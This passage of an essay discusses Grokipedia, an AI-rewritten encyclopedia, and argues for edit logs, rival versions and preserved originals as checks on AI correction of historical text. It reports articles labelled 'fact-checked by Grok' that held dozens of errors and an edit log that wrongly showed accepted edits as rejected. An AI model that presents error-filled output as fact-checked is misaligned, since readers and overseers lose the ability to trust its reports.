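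The log turned out to be unreliable. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found no decisions in more than three months. They also found that the log had changed many edits from accepted to rejected. A mass rewrite on 14 March had apparently broken the links between the edits and the passages they referred to, so the software marked the edits as rejected, even where the new wording was still in the article. This happened to nine of the ten edits that users made to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales in launch week.

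They could prove this only because the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, had saved an earlier copy of the log. Developers who rewrite historical text should therefore deposit their logs with an outside library and link each edit to a fixed version of the document.

Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that updates resumed in late September. Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, found two articles about himself, both labeled "fact-checked by Grok". One merged him with a baseball player of the same name and credited him with 19 years in the minor leagues. The other contained 32 errors. He still thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grok's ability to find obscure details, and says Wikipedia's article on him lacks any criticism of his work.

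Another safeguard is several rival versions, so that no single corrector decides for everyone. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy and change its articles, which is how Grokipedia began. Prospect describes a pro-Russian copy called Ruwiki, which draws on the successor to the Great Soviet Encyclopedia. Comparing versions can reveal what each side wanted to change, but chatbot users rarely know which version an answer came from. DiResta and Robertson quote a March 2026 count in which AI systems cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times and Wikipedia roughly 25 million times. Rival versions can also share errors, especially when one began as a copy of the other.

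Logs and rival versions both depend on the originals, and the main risk is that the corrector controls the only copy. Researchers could measure what Grok changed because Wikipedia's articles were still available for comparison, and an edit log is hard to verify without the original text. Keeping the originals also costs the least of the three, since even 886 billion tokens of plain text take up only a few terabytes.

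After the Soviet security chief Lavrentiy Beria fell from power in 1953, the publishers of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia sent subscribers replacement pages, including material on the Bering Sea, and told them to cut out the article on Beria and paste in the new pages. Subscribers who ignored the instructions, including libraries abroad, still had the article. A developer who rewrites a scanned newspaper should make sure that someone else has the original scan.
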